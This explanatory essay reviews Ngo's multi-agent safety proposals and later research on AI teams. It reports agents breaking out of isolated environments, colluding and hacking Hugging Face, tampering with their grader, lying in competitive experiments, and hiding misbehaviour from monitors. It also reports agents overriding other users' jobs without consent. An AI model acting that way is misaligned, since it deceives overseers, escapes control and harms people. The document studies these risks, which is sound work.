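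Haldane imagines a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. A brother or sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so ten rescues save five copies on average and lose one. A first cousin has a 1/8 chance, so ten rescues save 1.25 copies, only slightly more than the one lost. A first cousin once removed has a 1/16 chance, so ten rescues save only about 0.6 copies, and the gene tends to disappear.

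Agents that are copies of one network are more closely related to one another than siblings are, and they aren't related to people at all. On Haldane's reasoning, selection could make the copies care about one another but not about us. But that holds only if training keeps or discards agents according to how many of their copies survive. Ordinary self-play reinforces each copy for its own score, so copies can just as well learn to cheat one another. The more optimistic commenter then asked whether the worry was that AIs would evolve to be honest only with other AIs. That seems to be the right question, though nobody settled it. Group pressure would favour honesty towards people only if people belonged to the group and agents lost something by deceiving them.

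Designers could give people resources that agents need and let those people refuse to deal with agents known to lie. Designers could also hide which partners are human, so that agents can't behave well only towards one another. Hiding this would help only during training, since a deployed agent would usually know when it was dealing with a person.

During an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents had separate cybersecurity tasks in environments that were supposed to be isolated. They found a shared software registry and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan and colleagues describe an independent investigation by Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, which found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. Some agents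 also helped others without benefiting themselves, and some refused to take part. The incident shows that agents can help one another while working against the people who set their tasks. It isn't evidence about multi-agent training in particular, because nobody has established how the agents came to behave like this.

### Does competition make agents deceptive?

There is some evidence that it does. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers picked their favorite. The researchers trained the model on the winner. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another AI then checked the messages for problems such as false claims.

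El and Zou counted increases in bad behaviour in nine out of ten cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The increases were large in relative terms but started from low rates. In the version with audience comments, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, while Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. False claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.27 per cent, but they hardly helped it sell, since the trained model won only 50.5 per cent of its contests with the original.

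In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid against rivals for 50 imaginary contracts. The client saw only the bids, not the bidders' private information about their abilities and costs. After a session, the bidder reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The original instructions didn't mention deception, but the models told at least one falsehood in 84–94 per cent of sessions before reflecting and in 90–98 per cent afterwards. Their win rates rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent. After reflection guided towards honesty, two of the models deceived in a smaller share of their turns but told more falsehoods per session than after unguided reflection (over five, compared with just under four).

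Although the study's title refers to evolution, it tested a single round of reflection by models that were already lying in most sessions. It's better evidence that competition encourages existing deception than that competition creates it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid suspicion. The agents mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

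The incentive to lie probably carries over to Ngo's simulations. The simulated customers couldn't inspect the products, and the clients couldn't check the bidders' private information, so agents risked little by lying convincingly. But agents that live together for a long time could catch liars, remember them and warn others. Whether a simulated society favours honesty would then depend on the sort of conditions Ngo wants designers to change, such as who can observe whom. None of these experiments varied those conditions.

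### Could people detect the pretence?

Hubinger's *11 proposals* assesses a version of Ngo's approach that adds inspection. Developers would train agents in environments that reward honesty, cooperation and following human instructions, then look for deception using transparency tools (methods for examining what happens inside a network) and deliberately difficult tests. Hubinger judges every proposal by four criteria.

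One is outer alignment, meaning whether people would be happy with a model that fully pursued the objective it was trained on. Here that depends entirely on which behaviour does best in the environment, and Hubinger thinks this is very hard to predict in a complex multi-agent world. He treats agents that obey only to gain resources as an outer alignment problem, although he had called the similar worry in his comment an inner alignment problem. The distinction matters because it affects the remedy. If insincere agents score higher than sincere ones, designers need to change the environment. If the two score the same, as in the example of the patient hoarder, the result depends on which is easier for training to produce, and a better reward for obedience won't help unless it scores them differently.

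For inner alignment, Hubinger relies on inspection. If developers found a problem before deployment, they could throw the model away and start again. He finds it plausible they would catch an agent that had innocently learned the wrong goal. He doubts they would catch one that was actively trying to fool them, and suggests that checks would have to become part of training to stop deception from developing.

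That could backfire. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and others penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Checks on a network's internal workings might be harder to evade than checks on its writing, but an agent trained against any imperfect detector has some incentive to avoid detection.

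Hubinger's other two criteria are about whether developers would use the approach. The first is training competitiveness. Reinforcement learning in rich simulations could be far more expensive than training a language model, especially if making the environment safe also makes it harder to simulate. Hubinger says this won't matter if advanced AI turns out to require reinforcement learning, though he thinks a model might also acquire agency by imitating people. The second is performance competitiveness, or whether the finished AI could do the work people want from it. He thinks it would be difficult to design an environment that encourages all the necessary skills, from good decision-making to answering questions and perhaps fine motor control.

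In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, one contributor agreed that multi-agent safety deserved more attention, but said the ideas in Ngo's sequence would be much more convincing with evidence that they worked in current machine learning. Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, called Ngo's picture of how AGI might arise "important and plausible". He didn't particularly expect any of the proposals to be substantially useful, but he wasn't confident that they wouldn't be, and thought this might be the best anyone could hope for when so little was known about how interaction shapes agents.

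## Has AI developed the way the argument assumed?

In 2020, Ngo forecast that researchers might reach AGI by training many agents in a shared world. He also forecast that once anyone had built an AGI, by whatever method, people would run many copies of it and have them work together. So far the second forecast has held up much better than the first.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Two months after *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo published *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, which explains why he thought the choice of environment mattered. Training changes a network in small steps, each meant to improve its score a little. Even if a generally intelligent network would score far above any other in some environment, training might never find it, because a network with a set of narrow tricks can reach a point where no small change helps. The "easy paths hypothesis" is that training would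 reach general intelligence without much trouble in many environments. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, and that designers need to include particular features to keep networks from getting stuck. Ngo mentions multi-agent autocurricula, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback as possible features. His interest in multi-agent training makes most sense if the hard paths hypothesis is true, since otherwise designers wouldn't need to simulate a society.

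His main evidence for hard paths is again the narrowness of game-playing systems, which surprised people who had thought chess would require general intelligence.

Humans look like a counterexample, because nobody designed our ancestors' environment to make them intelligent. Ngo replies with an anthropic argument, which accounts for the fact that only some environments contain observers. Whether half of all environments with animals eventually produce general intelligence or only one in a million does, everyone who wonders about the question lives in one that did. So our existence proves that an undesigned environment can produce general intelligence, but is poor evidence about how easily that happens.

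Ngo also imagines giving another species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting its brain but not its body evolve for a hundred million years. He expects most species would never reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they are too solitary to need language or can't handle complex tools.

This is also a problem for *Multi-agent safety*. Ngo took autocurricula seriously there mainly because human intelligence arose among rivals and partners. But he also lists cooked meat, dexterous fingers and long childhoods among the things that may have helped our ancestors. If human intelligence required the whole combination, a simulation in which agents compete a lot but have no hands might not produce general intelligence. Ngo expects flexible handling of objects to be very difficult to simulate.

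### What GPT-3 changed

Some commenters doubted that environments were limiting progress. One pointed out that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on less than one full pass through its text. Ngo accepted that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. He asked what researchers would do if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, environments would become the bottleneck unless somebody worked on them first.

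Another objection weakened Ngo's argument more. Evolution faced a chicken-and-egg problem with language, because speaking is of little use until others can understand, and understanding is of little use until others can speak. A commenter argued that AI doesn't face this problem, since developers can give it human text, and that GPT-3 had learned a wide range of human-like concepts this way. Ngo agreed and edited his essay to say that AIs trained on gigabytes of text won't need to derive language from scratch. When Rohin Shah wrote that GPT-3's generality had made him more optimistic about designing environments, Ngo agreed again, calling GPT-3 "an update towards the environment not mattering as much as I thought".

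Six months later, though, Ngo still ranked multi-agent training among the most likely ways to build AGI in *Eight claims*. He also thought it plausible that training on text alone would stop producing gains before a model could reason well.

Culture came up again in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a discussion published in late 2021, in which Ngo wrote out a version of an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to the argument, chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulates, so evolution didn't select them for the skills that such a culture makes valuable. AIs will train in a cultural environment, with a great deal of language, from the beginning. This weakens one reason for simulating a society, which is to let agents develop their own culture.

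### How the leading models learn now

Developers of the leading models train them first on human text and then by reinforcement learning on tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures at about the time the first "reasoning models" came out in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. This supports Ngo's view that training on text alone would not be enough, but developers provided the missing practice on tasks without needing a population of agents.

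AI has advanced a long way by this route. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The rate of doubling is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves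 could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

Ngo had offered a similar measure in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview. He listed several possible marks of generality, including learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations and acting coherently for days, weeks or months. He explained that a system can manage in a narrow domain with memorised rules of thumb, but long tasks, varied environments and scarce data all require it to do more with less. By that standard, models that learned from text and then from tasks are already much more general than the game-playing agents of 2020.

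The hard paths hypothesis could still be right, however. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ngo warned in 2020 that networks get very good at exactly what they receive feedback on, and it is still hard to give feedback on good judgement.

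Developers therefore still need environments, though of a different kind. By 2025 some people were arguing that better environments for reinforcement learning would soon push progress above its existing trend. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, from September of that year, mostly dismisses the argument and predicts fairly steady progress. Steady progress would still be fast, since extrapolating the trend suggested that within three years AIs would complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. An important difference from Ngo's simulated worlds is that programming environments reward working code, which developers want, while the virtual food in his worlds is of no use to anyone.

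### Self-play between language models

The best recent evidence for Ngo's view of training comes from experiments that bring self-play back at a later stage. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. The model received a reward only at the end of each game, and whatever one side won, the other lost.

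After 400 steps of this training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the training included no problems like those in the tests. Some habits of reasoning seem to have carried over from the games. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations carried over less well, appearing in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of mathematics solutions.

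It mattered that the opponent kept improving. In a comparison run, a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against an earlier version of itself, as expected in an autocurriculum. The skills also transferred much better than those of the hide-and-seek agents.

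Self-play also needed a correction to work. In noughts and crosses the first player has an advantage, so winning as the first player is less impressive than winning as the second. Liu and colleagues kept a running average of each side's results in each game, and rewarded the model for beating that average. Without the correction, the model stopped reasoning and only announced its moves, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

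Still, *SPIRAL* supports a smaller claim than Ngo's. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. A copy of the model achieved more than half of the gain without any self-play, reaching 39.7 per cent by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model. A model already trained to reason improved only from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent. The games appear to help most when a model has learned a lot but has had little training in using it.

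### AGI as a collective

Ngo's forecast about deployment is in *AGIs as collectives*, another post in the *Shaping safer goals* sequence. He argues that even developers who train a single AGI will have strong incentives to copy it, because more copies do more work. If the work produces new knowledge, they will also want to connect the copies so that they can share it. He calls the result a collective AGI. His model is again humans, who became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of them built up a culture together, not because one of them was clever enough to take over the world.

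The essay compares a collective with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. A collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to pass information to one another in some standard language, and designers could limit how much they send. A commenter objected that agents short of bandwidth would compress their messages until they looked like noise. A collective would also be more flexible. Two people working together are less effective than one person with a brain twice the size would be, but it's much easier to change how people coordinate than how their brains work.

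Retraining a collective could be harder. When the group succeeds or fails as a whole, it's difficult to tell which member was responsible. If one agent tries a new skill and gets in the way of the others, the group's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying.

Ngo is torn about agency, meaning how strongly the system pursues goals. A collective might be less goal-directed than a single AGI if its members have different goals, though this seems less likely if they are copies of one model, since they would probably share most of their goals. But competition among members could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes people more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo concludes that how the members are trained matters most, and that otherwise it's unclear which kind of AGI to prefer.

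Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked what Ngo meant by calling one system "safer" than another. It could mean that the system makes a good long-term outcome more likely, or only that it is less likely to cause an immediate catastrophe. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be unsafe assume properties such as agency, unbounded goals and a lack of interpretability. The less a system has of those properties, the less the arguments apply to it. He admitted that the relationship might not be so simple, and that reducing a property might not make a system safer until the property fell below some threshold.

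Dai disagreed because he thought there were many separate routes to disaster. He also thought most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe and the few safe designs might well be highly agentic, so being less agentic didn't make a system safer. Ngo replied that most of the arguments on Dai's list had been scrutinized too little to deserve much confidence, and that anyone who proposes a way for the world to end has the burden of proof. Dai compared this to someone before the nuclear age worrying only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody had worked out the other dangers in detail. They didn't settle who had the burden of proof, but experiments with teams of AIs have since given some support to Dai's narrower point about agency.

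### Teams of AIs in 2026

People now deploy AIs in groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, came from a large number of agents working together, and programming tools include teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. The paper also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that simulated firms staffed by AI agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

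*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, and that safety researchers should take this possibility seriously. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". In its example, one agent takes on a financial report and has three others find the filings, extract the figures and run the calculations. None of the four could write the report alone. The members of Ngo's collective, by contrast, are each generally intelligent and all fairly alike. Tomašev and colleagues think cost will favour specialists, since the strongest models are too expensive for most jobs. They also worry that nobody would notice a patchwork AGI arriving, because developers usually test one system at a time.

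Their remedy partly resembles Ngo's structural modifications, but applies to agents already at work. Agents would trade services in a market closed off from the open internet, under rules designed to reward good behaviour. The remedy also includes monitoring, regulation and safeguards on each agent. The proposal includes no experiments, and part of its case is out of date because it relied on most models being unable to handle software tasks of even three hours. As single models take on longer and more varied work, Ngo's version looks more likely.

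Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model) built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The builders could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

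Programs written by teams missed more patients than those written by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its general ability or its results on the other.

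The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it was missing patients and less likely to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 points more of the cases than teams, and adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This adjustment can't establish the cause, and it explained much less of the gap on the recommender. But an intervention also supports the explanation. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the team's score by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

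The agents in these teams mostly kept to their assigned jobs, which is less agentic than checking and repairing the whole system, and the result was worse for patients. Ngo had allowed that less agency might not always be safer, and it wasn't for these moderately capable teams with a badly designed division of labour. This doesn't refute his concern about extreme agency, and all the models came from a single developer, Anthropic.

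Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams whose members all worked for the same client. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user and made the users share something scarce, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small to cover all their overnight computing jobs. A single coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team of agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent. Larger teams had a higher share of idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents did anything in teams of four, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or cut back another user's jobs without consent, but the GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

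The coordinator has an advantage in this comparison because it sees every request at once, but missing information doesn't fully explain the teams' failures. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams often failed to book an urgent patient even when the agent acting for that patient had all the relevant facts. Clearer booking instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

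These repairs fit Ngo's claim that a collective is easy to reorganise, but different tasks needed different repairs. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of the checkout made almost no difference when agents were ordering food or booking trips for a group. Stopping an agent from checking out until it had read its messages did help with those tasks. When the researchers reran trips and orders in which an Opus 5 team had ignored a user's request, the team honoured the request 73 per cent of the time under that rule, compared with 46 per cent with no change.
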